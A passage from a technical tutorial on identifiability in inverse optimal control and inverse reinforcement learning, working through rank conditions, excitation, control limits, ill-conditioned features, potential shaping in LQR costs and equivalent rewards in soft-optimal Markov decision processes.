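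Some earlier methods set the costate after the last recorded step to zero, as if the movement had ended there. For the cart, this leaves $12w_1-8w_2=0$ and $4w_1-4w_2=0$, which conflict. A least-squares fit whose weights sum to 1 gives $(0.41,0.59)$ instead of $(0.33,0.67)$. Recording a third step improves this to $(0.37,0.63)$, because less of the movement is missing.

The error can be much worse when the recording contains little motion. Jin and colleagues simulated an LQR with two state variables over 100 steps, with true weights in the ratio 3:5:1. When the recording began at step 6 or later, after most of the motion had died out, the earlier methods returned weights proportional to $(0.018,-0.382,0.924)$ until the recording reached the end of the movement. The true cost penalises deviations in the second state variable most heavily, but this estimate rewards them. Keeping the unknown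 costate in the equations gave the right weights after about 20 steps, wherever the recording began.

### What further observations add

Each new observation adds rows to $H$ and also changes the existing rows, since the unknown costate moves one step later. If the observer has recorded only step 1, the matrix is $(8,-8,1)$. The update for step 2 is

$$\begin{pmatrix}12&-8&1\\4&-4&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}8&-8&1\\0&-4&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\4&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

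The first matrix on the right is the old one with a new row below it. The second replaces $p_2$ with $p_3+4w_1$. Adding a row cannot lower the rank, and multiplying by an invertible matrix leaves it unchanged. The second matrix is invertible whenever the derivative of the next state with respect to the current state is invertible, so Jin and colleagues make this a condition. This condition fails if part of the current state has no effect on the next state.

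After step 1 alone, any pair of weights fits with a suitable $p_2$. After step 2 the rank is 2, the maximum, so step 3 adds nothing if the data are perfect. More observations can solve the problem if the early part of the recording was uninformative, but they can't raise the rank above what the features and the movement allow.

### Features the conditions cannot tell apart

If two independent weight vectors both make the whole movement optimal, the rank stays below $r+n-1$ however long the observer watches. The simplest cause is a redundant feature. Suppose the features for a hand movement are squared horizontal speed, squared vertical speed and squared total speed. The third is the sum of the other two, so the weights $(1,1,0)$ and $(1001,1001,-1000)$ define the same cost for every movement. Both give the same predictions, but someone who took the weight of $-1000$ on squared total speed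 literally would conclude that the person likes to move fast.

As Jin and colleagues point out, the generous feature list they suggest is therefore more likely to contain several explanations of the same movement. A short list, however, may omit a feature that the true cost needs. In that case, the rank will probably rise to $r+n$ as data accumulate. Only the zero vector then solves the equations, which is a useful sign that the list is inadequate.

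A feature can also have no influence on the recorded decisions. Suppose a driver's cost includes a penalty for coming within 20 metres of another car, and the recording comes from an empty road. The penalty and its gradient are zero throughout, so its column in $H$ is zero and any weight on it fits the recording equally well.

The optimality conditions contain the gradients of the features, so a feature whose value never changes can still help determine the weights. Suppose someone keeps a room at a steady 19°C when it is 9°C outside. The cost has a weight $w_1$ on the squared distance from a comfortable 21°C and a weight $w_2$ on the square of the heating power, which is proportional to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. In suitable units the cost is $w_1(x-21)^2+w_2(x-9)^2$, where $x$ is the indoor temperature. Setting its derivative at $x=19$ to zero gives $-4w_1+20w_2=0$,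 so $w_1=5w_2$. A single constant temperature determines the ratio of the weights because both features have nonzero gradients at 19°C.

### Movements that are too much alike

Even with well-chosen features, a recording may contain too little variety. Engineers call the necessary variety *excitation*. Consider a mass on a rail, with position $x$ and velocity $v$, where the control $u$ is its acceleration. Its cost is $\int(q_1x^2+q_2v^2+u^2)\,dt$, so the effort weight is fixed at 1. An observer sees the mass start at $x=1$ with $v=-1$ and follow $x=e^{-t}$. Then $v=-e^{-t}$ and $u=e^{-t}$, and every instant is a smaller copy of the one before. The optimality conditions reduce to a single equation,

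$$1-q_2+q_1=0 .$$

The weights $(4,5)$ and $(99,100)$ both satisfy it and make exactly this movement optimal. But they predict different movements from other starting states. If the mass starts at rest at $x=1$, an agent with weights $(4,5)$ brings it to 0.60 after one second, while one with weights $(99,100)$ brings it to 0.41.

Recording the same start again, or for longer, gives the same equation. A different start can give a second one. If the mass starts with $v=-2$ and follows $x=e^{-2t}$, the conditions give $16-4q_2+q_1=0$. The two equations have the single solution $(q_1,q_2)=(4,5)$. One recording of the release from rest would also be enough, because that path, $2e^{-t}-e^{-2t}$, contains both exponentials.

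Islam, Herrmann and Carrasco (2024), in *Solvability of the Inverse Optimal Control problem based on the minimum principle*, prove a general version of this failure. They study linear systems with two state variables and one control, where the effort weight is known and each squared state has its own weight. Movement along a single non-oscillating mode, a pattern that decays exponentially without changing shape, can't determine the weights.

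In one simulation, the system was $\dot x_1=x_2$, $\dot x_2=-0.64x_1-0.16x_2+u$, with a true weight of 20 on each squared state. There were four unknowns, the two weights and two costates, but when the system started along one mode, the test matrix had rank 3. The recovered weights were far from 20.

Recovery worked better with oscillating movements, because the balance between the state variables keeps changing. In another simulation, with true weights of 32 and 2, Islam and colleagues recovered values close to the truth using the residual method of Johnson and colleagues. A second method, which enforces the costate equation exactly and minimises only the violation of the control condition, failed on the same recording. It requires an integral over the whole future, which diverges because one mode of the uncontrolled system grows at a rate of 3 while the recorded motion decays at a rate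 of about 2.8. The recording evidently contained enough information, since the residual method succeeded. A failed recovery can therefore be due to the algorithm, so the analyst should check the rank before blaming the data.

### Testing how the response changes with the weights

The recovery matrix tests which weights fit a recording. The local identifiability condition of Yu and Wang, that every small change in the weights must shift the recorded quantities to first order, leads to a different matrix. The derivative of the response with respect to a weight is its *sensitivity*. If $s_i(t)$ is the sensitivity of the recorded quantities to weight $i$, the Gram matrix has entries

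$$G_{ij}=\int_0^T s_i(t)\cdot s_j(t)\,dt .$$

For a small change $h$ in the weights, $h^\top Gh$ is approximately the squared change in the response, added up over time. $G$ is *positive definite* if $h^\top Gh$ is positive for every nonzero $h$. This is the same condition in matrix form. The proof also requires that the weights are not on the edge of their allowed range. For the mass that follows $e^{-t}$, raising $q_1$ and $q_2$ by the same amount leaves the movement unchanged, so $h^\top Gh=0$ for $h=(1,1)$ and $G$ is not positive definite.

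The size of $G$ matters as well as its sign. For the continuous-time cart with $w_2=1$ and starting point 1, the path is $e^{-kt}$ with $k=\sqrt{w_1}$. If the observer records only positions, $G$ is a single number:

$$G=\int_0^\infty\left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial w_1}\right)^2dt=\int_0^\infty\frac{t^2e^{-2kt}}{4k^2}\,dt=\frac{1}{16k^5}.$$

$G$ is 1/512 at a gain of 2 and 1/1,600,000 at a gain of 10. Both values are positive, so $w_1$ is locally identifiable at either gain. But an error in the recorded path shifts the estimate of $w_1$ roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt G$, so the same error can shift it about 56 times as far at the higher gain. At that gain, the cart reaches its target so quickly that its path contains little evidence about how strongly it was pulled there.

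### Controls at their limits

Limits on the control also remove information. Suppose a heater's output $u$ cannot exceed 1, and its owner minimises $w(u-3)^2+u^2$, where 3 is the most comfortable output. For $w=5$ the best output without a limit would be 2.5, so the owner runs the heater at 1.

At a limit, the gradient of the cost need not be zero. The optimality condition has an extra term, a multiplier $\eta\ge0$, which measures how strongly the agent would push past the limit:

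$$2w(u-3)+2u+\eta=0 .$$

At $u=1$ this gives $\eta=4w-2$. The observation adds one equation and one new unknown, so the only constraint on $w$ is that $\eta$ can't be negative, which means $w\ge0.5$. As with the agent that travels at its top speed, the observation gives only a range. Recording the heater for a month at full output doesn't narrow the range, because every reading adds a new multiplier. In terms of the Gram matrix, the sensitivity is zero because a small change in $w$ leaves the output at 1.

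*Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger, 2025) examines the effect of noise in such recordings. The usual residual method for problems with limits estimates a multiplier wherever the recording is exactly at a limit and sets it to zero elsewhere. With continuous measurement noise, a reading almost never equals the limit. The method therefore sets all the multipliers to zero and treats the agent as if it had no limits. For the heater, a reading of 0.98 gives $w=0.98/2.02=0.49$, although the true weight is 5. Unlike the earlier failures, this one is not apparent from the result, because the equation has a single solution that looks reasonable.

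A simple repair is to treat any reading above the limit as being at the limit, but Rickenbach and colleagues point out that this doesn't help when noise pushes a reading below the limit, as in the heater example. They replace each limit with a steep penalty on crossing it and estimate the penalty's strength along with the weights. They prove that this gives the same weights as the usual method when the data are perfect. For noisy data, an approximate form of the penalty also counts readings near the limit, and it performed better than the usual relaxations in simulations of three systems. But no treatment of the multipliers can narrow the range $w\ge0.5$ if the heater never leaves its limit. The observer needs data from a milder day, when the owner chooses an output below 1.

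### When the shape of the features is also unknown

So far the analyst has chosen features such as squared force in advance. Researchers who study how people share a load among their fingers often want to leave the shape of the cost open, so they assume only that it is a sum of functions, one for each finger's force.

Suppose two fingers exert forces $x_1$ and $x_2$ that must add up to $F$, and the cost is $x_1^2+2x_2^2$. At the optimum, the cost's derivatives with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal, so $2x_1=4x_2$ and the first finger supplies two thirds of the force. The cost $x_1^4+8x_2^4$ gives $4x_1^3=32x_2^3$, so again $x_1=2x_2$. Both costs predict the same split for every $F$, so recording more values of $F$ can't separate them. If the features are $x_1^2$, $x_2^2$, $x_1^4$ and $x_2^4$, the weights $(1,2,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,8)$ fit equally well, and so does any mixture of the two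 with positive coefficients.

A second requirement can remove the ambiguity. Let three fingers press on a bar at positions −1, 0 and 1, and let the task specify both the total force and the total torque. At the optimum, the derivative of each finger's cost must equal a constant plus another constant times the finger's position. The derivatives for the outer fingers therefore add up to twice the derivative for the middle one:

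$$g_1'(x_1)-2g_2'(x_2)+g_3'(x_3)=0 .$$

If the costs are $w_ix_i^2$, this becomes $w_1x_1-2w_2x_2+w_3x_3=0$, a plane in the space of the three forces. When the experimenter varies force and torque independently, the recorded forces fill part of that plane. Costs made only of fourth powers would require a relation among the cubes of the forces. Substituting $x_2=(w_1x_1+w_3x_3)/(2w_2)$ into this cubic relation produces terms such as $x_1^2x_3$ that do not cancel, so the fourth powers no longer fit.

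The same reasoning gives general conditions for uniqueness when the cost is a sum of smooth functions of single variables and the constraints are linear and known:

- There are at least two independent constraints.
- Their required values vary independently, so the observed optima fill a surface with as many dimensions as there are constraints.
- The constraints don't divide the variables into groups with no constraint in common.

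Under these conditions the cost is unique up to a positive factor, a constant, and linear terms whose sum is the same for every choice the task allows. One such term is a multiple of the total force, which the task fixes.

Each condition rules out an ambiguity. If the experimenter always asks for 10 newtons and varies only the torque, the three forces trace a single curve, and many differently shaped cost functions fit that curve. If each hand holds its own separate load, the constraints fall into two groups. Multiplying the left hand's cost function by 10 then doesn't change the optimal forces, so the data can't show whether effort is weighted more heavily in one hand than in the other.

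### Nearly parallel features

With real data, the rank condition nearly fails more often than it fails exactly. Two features may differ slightly along the recording, so unlimited perfect data would separate them, but the errors in the actual data are larger than the difference.

Suppose an agent chooses a control $u$ with two components. Its effort cost is $\tfrac12\|u\|^2$ with a weight of 1, and two other features have gradients $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.01)$ with respect to the control. These gradients point in directions only about 0.6 degrees apart. At the optimum the weighted gradients cancel the gradient of the effort, which is $u$ itself:

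$$w_1\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}+w_2\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.01\end{pmatrix}=-u .$$

If the true weights are $(1,1)$, the right-hand side is $(2,0.01)$. An observer who measures it exactly gets the equations $w_1+w_2=2$ and $0.01w_2=0.01$, which give $(1,1)$.

If the second component is wrong by 0.2, the observer measures $(2,0.21)$. The second equation becomes $0.01w_2=0.21$, which gives $w_2=21$, and the first then gives $w_1=-19$. An error of the same size in the other direction gives $(21,-19)$. An error of 0.2 in the first component changes the weights much less, to $(1.2,1)$.

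| Measured right-hand side | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2,\,0.01)$, exact | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $(2,\,0.21)$ | −19 | 21 | 2 |
| $(2,\,-0.19)$ | 21 | −19 | 2 |
| $(2.2,\,0.01)$ | 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 |

Only the sum is well determined, because it changes by no more than the measurement error, while the individual weights change by up to a hundred times that error.

The *singular values* of a matrix measure this difference. They are the factors by which the matrix stretches or shrinks vectors along certain perpendicular directions. Here the matrix turns weights into the right-hand side of the equation:

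$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0.01\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix has singular values of about 1.41 and 0.0071. The larger corresponds almost exactly to the direction $(1,1)$, in which both weights rise together, and the smaller to $(-1,1)$, in which one rises as the other falls. Recovering the weights reverses the multiplication, so it divides each component of the error by the corresponding singular value. The error of 0.2 lies almost entirely in the component divided by the smaller value, so it grows to $0.2/0.0071\approx28$, the length of the change from $(1,1)$ to $(-19,21)$. The matrix's condition number, the ratio of its two singular values, is about 200.

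If the smaller singular value were zero, the direction $(-1,1)$ would span the null space, and adding any multiple of it to the weights would leave the fit unchanged. When the singular value is small but not zero, moving the weights along this direction changes the fit only slightly. Least-squares software still returns a single answer, but noise largely determines where that answer lies along the direction.

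Repeating the measurement reduces these errors slowly. If each component has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the sum of the weights also has a standard deviation of 0.1, but each individual weight has a standard deviation of about 10. Averaging $n$ recordings divides the errors by $\sqrt{n}$, so reducing the standard deviation of $w_2$ to 0.1 would take 10,000 recordings. A single recording of another movement, in which the second feature's gradient is $(1,1)$ instead of $(1,0.01)$, would determine $w_2$ equally well. An analyst who can choose the experiment should therefore look for movements in which the features' gradients point in clearly different directions before repeating the same movement.

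Noise also makes the rank harder to check, because a noisy recovery matrix almost always has full rank, which leaves the zero vector as the only exact solution. Jin and colleagues therefore compare the two smallest singular values. A smallest value near zero means that some nonzero vector nearly solves the equations, and a much larger second-smallest value means that only one direction does. They accept a recording once the second-smallest is at least 100 times the smallest.

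They tested this rule on a simulated one-second movement of a two-joint arm, sampled 2,000 times, with true weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the squared torques. With perfect data, counting equations and unknowns gives a minimum of three samples. With noise of standard deviation 0.0001 in the recorded path, the rule needed 101 samples on average, and with ten times as much noise it needed 289. Adding four irrelevant features, the cubes and fourth powers of the torques, raised the theoretical minimum only to five samples, but it raised the average at the lower noise level from 101 to 414. The average error in the weights stayed around 0.3% or less in all tests. These results are encouraging, but the simulated arm was exactly optimal, and the candidate features always included the true ones.

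Singular values also depend on units. If two features have gradients $(1,0)$ and $(0,0.001)$, the ratio of the singular values is 1,000, even though the features are perfectly distinguishable. Measuring the second feature in units a thousand times smaller makes the singular values equal. Rescaling can't do the same for gradients of $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.01)$, because it doesn't change the angle between them. Analysts should therefore rescale the features to comparable sizes before interpreting a small singular value as a sign of near-redundancy.

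### What large cancelling weights imply about the cost

If each feature accumulates to 1 along the path, the weights $(-19,21)$ contribute −19 and 21 to the cost. These add up to 2, exactly as with the true weights. As shares of that total, they are −950% and 1,050%, which are no use for judging priorities. An equally likely error would have reversed the signs, so they are not evidence that the agent seeks the first feature and avoids the second. The size of the weights is also not evidence that either feature matters about twenty times as much as effort.

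On the recorded data, the imputed cost still predicts well. It gives a control of $(-2,-0.21)$, where the true cost gives $(-2,-0.01)$, so the prediction is off only by the original measurement error. The error stays small wherever the two features keep nearly the same gradients. These weights can therefore pass a test on more recordings of the same kind.

The recovered weights predict the wrong control when the features' gradients differ. Suppose that in a new situation the first feature still has a gradient of $(1,0)$, but the second has a gradient of $(0.5,0)$. With the true weights, the first component of the combined gradient is 1.5, so the agent chooses a control of −1.5. With the recovered weights, it is $-19+10.5=-8.5$, so the predicted control is +8.5. The two large terms no longer cancel, and the prediction has the wrong sign and more than five times the correct magnitude.

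An analyst can often detect this before using the cost function elsewhere by refitting the weights on different subsets of the recordings. If two weights vary widely in opposite directions while their sum hardly changes, the sum is the result worth reporting. A penalty on large weights would prevent the wide variation but would not add evidence about how the sum divides between the two features.

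## Different cost matrices and reward functions that produce the same behaviour

Recording more varied movements can determine many weights that a single movement leaves ambiguous. But some ambiguity can remain even when an observer knows what the agent would do in every state. This happens when the cost is a full matrix, with weights on products of state variables as well as on their squares, or when the reward can be any function of state and action.

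### A weight that never affects the gains

Take again the mass on a rail, with position $x_1$, velocity $x_2$ and acceleration $u$ as the control. Engineers call this system the double integrator, because integrating the control twice gives the position. A full cost matrix adds a weight on the product of position and velocity:

$$\int_0^\infty\left(q_{11}x_1^2+2q_{12}x_1x_2+q_{22}x_2^2+u^2\right)dt .$$

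The effort weight $R$ is 1, which fixes the scale. If $P$ has entries $p_{11}$, $p_{12}$ and $p_{22}$, the Riccati equation becomes three scalar equations:

$$q_{11}=p_{12}^2,\qquad q_{12}=p_{12}p_{22}-p_{11},\qquad q_{22}=p_{22}^2-2p_{12} .$$

The optimal control is $u=-k_1x_1-k_2x_2$ with $k_1=p_{12}$ and $k_2=p_{22}$, so

$$k_1=\sqrt{q_{11}},\qquad k_2=\sqrt{q_{22}+2\sqrt{q_{11}}} .$$

The weight $q_{12}$ affects only $p_{11}$, which doesn't appear in either gain.

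Suppose an observer measures $k_1=k_2=4$. Then $q_{11}=16$ and $q_{22}=16-8=8$, but $q_{12}$ could be anything. Analysts usually require $Q$ to be positive semidefinite, which means no state has a negative cost. This requirement, not the data, limits $q_{12}$ to between about −11.3 and 11.3, because $q_{12}^2$ cannot exceed $16\times8$.

The table gives the total cost of two controllers when the mass starts at rest at $x_1=1$.

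| Gains $(k_1,k_2)$ | $q_{12}=-10$ | $q_{12}=0$ | $q_{12}=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 26 | 16 | 6 |
| (1, 2) | 32.25 | 22.25 | 12.25 |

Raising $q_{12}$ by 10 lowers both costs by 10, so the gains $(4,4)$ stay ahead by 6.25.

The same behaviour fits both a positive $q_{12}$, which appears to reward movement towards the target, and a negative one, which appears to reward movement away from it. The cost contributions are equally ambiguous, even though they don't depend on units. With $q_{12}=0$, squared position contributes 10 of the total of 16, or 63%. With $q_{12}=10$, it still contributes 10, but the product term contributes −10, which reduces the total to 6.

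### Total derivatives and potential shaping

The product drops out because velocity is the rate of change of position. This makes $2x_1x_2$ the rate of change of $x_1^2$, so its integral depends only on the two ends of the movement:

$$\int_0^T2x_1x_2\,dt=x_1(T)^2-x_1(0)^2 .$$

Such a term is a *total derivative*. If the mass settles at the target, the right-hand side is $-x_1(0)^2$, which no controller can change.

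The same reasoning applies to any linear system $\dot x=Ax+Bu$. For a symmetric matrix $S$,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(x^\top Sx\right)=x^\top(A^\top S+SA)x+2x^\top SBu .$$

If $SB=0$, the right-hand side doesn't depend on the control. Adding $A^\top S+SA$ to $Q$ then changes the cost by an amount that depends only on the states at the start and end of the movement. For the mass, the matrices with $SB=0$ have a single nonzero entry $s$ in the top left corner, and $A^\top S+SA$ adds $s$ to $q_{12}$.

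Over a finite horizon, the final state depends on the control, so the terminal matrix $H$ has to change along with $Q$. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* (Yu, Ni and Jiang, 2026) proves that replacing $Q$ with $Q+\tau(A^\top S+SA)$ and $H$ with $H-\tau S$ leaves the optimal control unchanged for any number $\tau$. The paper calls this potential shaping, a term from reinforcement learning.

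With $n$ state variables and $m$ independent inputs, there are $(n-m)(n-m+1)/2$ independent choices of $S$. The mass has one, and a system with two joint angles, two joint velocities and two torques has three. If the inputs can push every state variable directly, there are none. In a mechanical system, a force changes a velocity at once but changes a position only through the velocity, so some potential shaping is always possible unless the analyst restricts $Q$ or $H$.

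Using only squared position and squared velocity as features assumes that $q_{12}=0$. If the features also include the product of position and velocity, the recovery matrix of Jin and colleagues can't reach its maximum rank, because a change in the unknown costate can exactly offset any change in $q_{12}$.

### What a deadline reveals

Suppose the task ends at a fixed time $T$. The weight $q_{12}$ then adds $q_{12}x_1(T)^2$ to the cost, apart from a constant, so it acts exactly like a penalty on the final position. An observer who knows the true terminal penalty $h_{11}$ can recover $q_{12}$ from the behaviour, but otherwise can recover only the sum $q_{12}+h_{11}$. For example, the pairs $(q_{12},h_{11})=(5,0)$, $(3,2)$ and $(0,5)$ all produce the same movements.

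Costs that produce the same behaviour on a task without a deadline can therefore produce different behaviour on a task with one. With $q_{11}$ still at 16, $q_{22}$ still at 8 and no terminal penalty, the optimal gain on position a tenth of a second before the deadline is about 1.05 if $q_{12}=10$, 0.08 if $q_{12}=0$ and −0.90 if $q_{12}=-10$. A negative gain pushes the mass away from the target. An analyst who recovers a cost from long movements and applies it to a short, timed movement could therefore predict control in the wrong direction.

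Zhang, Umenberger and Hu (2018), in *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, prove that only one $Q$ produces the observed closed-loop behaviour if the movement has a fixed end time and at least $n+2$ time points. They assume that $R$ is the identity matrix, there is no terminal penalty, $A$ is invertible, no input is redundant, and the system is *controllable*, meaning that some sequence of controls can bring it from any state to any other.

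The proof works backwards from the final time. Suppose $Q$ and $Q+\Delta Q$ produce the same gains at every step. Both have $P=0$ at the final time. One step earlier, their $P$ matrices differ by $\Delta Q$, and equal gains require $B^\top\Delta Q=0$, so $\Delta Q$ can't involve any direction that the control affects immediately. Going back another step gives $B^\top A^\top\Delta Q=0$, which excludes the directions that the control reaches in two steps. In a controllable system, the control reaches every direction within $n$ steps, so $\Delta Q=0$.

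This theorem assumes that the observer knows the feedback rule at every step. For actual recordings, Zhang and colleagues give a rank test that requires at least as many equations as $Q$ has distinct entries. A single recording of the mass needs at least five time points to pass this test.

The requirement that $Q$ be positive semidefinite can also determine a weight that the equations alone leave free. Suppose the mass has no deadline and the observer measures $k_1=4$ and $k_2=\sqrt8$. Then $q_{11}=16$ and $q_{22}=0$. Since $q_{12}^2$ can't exceed $q_{11}q_{22}=0$, $q_{12}$ must be zero.

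*Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (Zhang and Ringh, 2023) studies agents that work indefinitely against random disturbances and minimise their average cost per step. With $R$ equal to the identity matrix, $Q$ is always identifiable if there are as many independent inputs as state variables. If there are fewer, no positive definite $Q$ is identifiable, because it can always be changed slightly without altering the behaviour or making any cost negative.

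One of their examples is a discrete-time version of the mass. Apart from disturbances, its position $p$ and velocity $v$ follow $p_{t+1}=p_t+v_t$ and $v_{t+1}=v_t+u_t$. The true cost penalises only squared position and squared control. Adding $\alpha(v^2+2pv)$ for a small positive $\alpha$ leaves the optimal gain unchanged, since

$$v_t^2+2p_tv_t=(p_t+v_t)^2-p_t^2 .$$

This is the change in squared position from one step to the next, again apart from disturbances. Its long-run average doesn't depend on the controller, provided the position stays bounded on average. In this example, the weight on squared velocity is undetermined because both 0 and 0.5 fit.

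Zhang and Ringh prove that their estimated gain converges to the true gain as the number of recordings grows, even where the estimated $Q$ may not converge to the true $Q$. The gain is enough to predict how the same agent will behave in the same task.

### Recovering the effort and terminal weights

With one input, setting $R=1$ only fixes the scale of the weights. With several inputs, setting $R$ to the identity matrix also assumes a particular trade-off between effort in one input and effort in another. The behaviour of two independent carts doesn't determine this trade-off. If both carts have a gain of 2, effort weights of $(1,1)$ with position weights of $(4,4)$ fit as well as effort weights of $(0.5,1.5)$ with position weights of $(2,6)$.

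Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator*, examine which matrices an observer can recover over a finite horizon. They assume the observer knows the dynamics and the gain $K(t)$ at all times.

| Known in advance | Unknown | When the answer is unique |
|---|---|---|
| $Q$ and $H$ | $R$ | Exactly when the rows of $K(t)$ are linearly independent over the horizon |
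| $H$ | $R$ | If $HB$ has rank $m$ |
| $R$ and $H$ | $Q$ | If the system is controllable |
| $R$ and $Q$ | $H$ | If the system is controllable |
| $R$ | $Q$ and $H$ | If the system is controllable and a further matrix has full column rank |

Recovering $R$ relies on the condition $B^\top P(t)=RK(t)$. An observer who knows $Q$ and $H$ can compute $P(t)$ without knowing $R$, because the observed gain can replace $R$ in the Riccati equation. The condition then becomes a linear equation for $R$. If some fixed combination of the inputs stays at zero throughout, whatever the state, the rows of $K(t)$ are linearly dependent and the observer can't determine the cost of that combination from the behaviour.

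If the observer knows only $H$, the feedback gain at the final time can be enough to find $R$, because $P(T)=H$. For the mass, this gives $R=h_{22}/k_2(T)$, where $h_{22}$ is the terminal weight on squared velocity and $k_2(T)$ is the final velocity gain. If $h_{22}=6$ and $k_2(T)=3$, then $R=2$.

The rank condition in the last row of the table can hold only if there are as many independent inputs as state variables, because potential shaping changes $Q$ and $H$ together without changing $K(t)$. The mass does not satisfy the condition, since its behaviour determines only $q_{12}+h_{11}$. To recover both matrices for a mechanical system, the analyst needs to know more about their form.

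### When the dynamics are also unknown

Yu and colleagues consider an observer who doesn't know the dynamics either, and ask when recordings of states and controls over a finite horizon determine $A$, $B$, $Q$, $R$ and $H$ together. They fix the common scale factor by requiring $\mathrm{tr}(R)=m$. They also assume that $H=\alpha Q$ for a known scalar $\alpha$, and that the starting states of the recordings span the state space.

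Assuming $H=\alpha Q$ removes the ambiguity that shaping creates for the mass. Shaping raises $q_{12}$ by $s$ and lowers $h_{11}$ by $s$. Keeping $H=\alpha Q$ would require $h_{12}$ to rise by $\alpha s$ and $h_{11}$ to stay the same, so $s$ must be zero.

The theorem requires the terminal penalty to have the same shape as the running cost, which is a strong assumption about the agent. Someone reaching for a cup may care about hand position mainly at the end of the reach but about speed throughout. The terminal penalty and running cost then have different shapes, and the theorem doesn't apply.

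Yu and colleagues divide the recovery into three stages and define a *conditioning index* for each. A stage has a unique answer if its index is positive, but it amplifies errors strongly if the index is near zero.

The state-richness index $c_X$ measures how well the recordings determine the gain $K$. At each time $t$, the columns of $X(t)$ are the states from all recordings, and the columns of $U(t)$ are the corresponding controls. Since $U=-KX$, the gain is unique if the states span the state space. The index is the smallest eigenvalue of $X(t)X(t)^\top$ over all times in the movement.

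The gain-variation index $c_{AB}$ concerns the dynamics. The observer can recover the closed-loop matrix $A-BK(t)$ from the recordings, but has to separate $A$ from $B$. If a cart has unknown dynamics $\dot x=ax+bu$, its gain stays at 2 and its distance shrinks at a rate of 2, then $a-2b=-2$, which fits both $(a,b)=(0,1)$ and $(1,1.5)$. With a deadline and no terminal penalty, the gain falls to zero at the end. The closed-loop rate at that moment equals $a$. If the observer finds that this rate is 0, then $b=1$.

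Writing $\bar K$ for the average gain, $c_{AB}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of

$$\int_0^T\left(K(t)-\bar K\right)\left(K(t)-\bar K\right)^\top dt .$$

With one input, this is positive whenever the gain changes, but with several inputs it is positive only if the gain varies in every input direction. A deadline doesn't guarantee that the gain varies. For example, if the cart has weights $(4,1)$ and $\alpha=0.5$, its terminal weight of 2 keeps the gain at 2 throughout.

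The cost index $c_{QRH}$ measures how badly the cost violates $B^\top P(t)=RK(t)$ after a unit-size change to the weights $Q$ and $R$. It is the smallest such violation over all changes that respect the two assumptions about $R$ and $H$, so it plays the same role as the smallest singular value does for nearly parallel features.

If $c_{AB}$ and $c_{QRH}$ are both positive, no other dynamics and cost in the assumed class produce the same recordings. If the true $Q$ is positive definite, a positive $c_{QRH}$ is also necessary.

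In simulations, Yu and colleagues tested a method based on these stages. One system had two masses joined by springs and dampers, with true weights between about 0.7 and 1.2 on the diagonals of $Q$ and $R$. With noise of about 3% of the signal, the median squared error in $Q$ and $R$ fell from 0.0635 with 30 recordings to 0.0163 with 1,000, a factor of about four. Averaging independent errors would have reduced it by a factor of about 33, so more recordings evidently didn't remove every source of error.

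Using the variation in the gain also gave more accurate results than an otherwise identical method that estimates the dynamics by ordinary least squares. On a chain of six masses with 10% noise, it reduced the squared error in the dynamics by 54% and in the weights by 65%. On another system, with four state variables, two inputs and only 16 recordings, it reduced the relative squared error in the predicted movement from 0.122 to 0.0012.

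The indices also helped locate failures. In one test, the observer saw only the first 0.2 seconds of a four-second movement, in eight recordings with small starting displacements. Here $c_X$ was 0.028, $c_{AB}$ was 0.005 and $c_{QRH}$ was zero to the precision reported, and the relative error in the predicted movement was 0.93. In another test, the cost stage used only the first 3% of the horizon. The dynamics were still accurate, with $c_{AB}$ at 1.87, but $c_{QRH}$ fell to 0.056 and the recovered weights were poor. A researcher who sees this second pattern needs data from later in the movement.

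All the simulated agents were exactly optimal, and the observer recorded every state variable and control. The experiments therefore don't show how the method performs on agents whose costs fall outside the assumed class.

### Rewards that can be any function of state and action

In IRL, the reward may be any function $r(s,a)$ and is often not quadratic. The usual setting is a *Markov decision process*, in which an agent in state $s$ picks an action $a$, receives the reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s'\mid s,a)$. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1.

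Suppose the agent is noisy in the way that probabilistic methods assume, so that it picks actions with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q(s,a))$, where $Q(s,a)$ now denotes the value of an action. Such an agent is called *soft-optimal* or *Boltzmann-rational*. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, characterise every reward that could explain its choices. Let $\pi(a\mid s)$ be the observed choice probabilities, all positive, and let $v$ be any function of the state. Then exactly one reward makes $\pi$ soft-optimal and gives each state the value $v(s)$:

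$$r(s,a)=\frac1\beta\ln\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s') .$$

The observer sees the choice probabilities $\pi$ but not $v$. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ entries, but $\pi$ provides only $n(k-1)$ independent constraints, so $n$ degrees of freedom remain.

The terms containing $v$ are the counterpart of a total derivative. Along a path $s_0,s_1,s_2,\dots$ their discounted sum is

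$$v(s_0)-\gamma v(s_1)+\gamma\left(v(s_1)-\gamma v(s_2)\right)+\dots=v(s_0),$$

which depends only on where the agent starts. Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced potential shaping in this form in 1999.

Here $v$ doesn't need to satisfy any condition like $SB=0$, because the reward can depend on the state and action together. The same is true of the cart if its cost can include the product of state and control. Since $2xu$ is the rate of change of $x^2$, the cost $4x^2+2sxu+u^2$ gives a gain of 2 for every $s$.

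A small example shows how different the equivalent rewards can be. Every hour, a person chooses room A or room B for the next hour, and picks A 80% of the time whichever room they are in. The example uses $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$.

- With $v=0$ in both rooms, the reward is $\ln0.8=-0.22$ for choosing A and $\ln0.2=-1.61$ for choosing B. Choosing A is worth 1.39 more, and the current room doesn't matter.
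- With $v=1.54$ in room A and 0 in room B, both actions earn −0.07 in room A and −1.61 in room B. Being in A is worth 1.54 more, and the choice itself is worth nothing.

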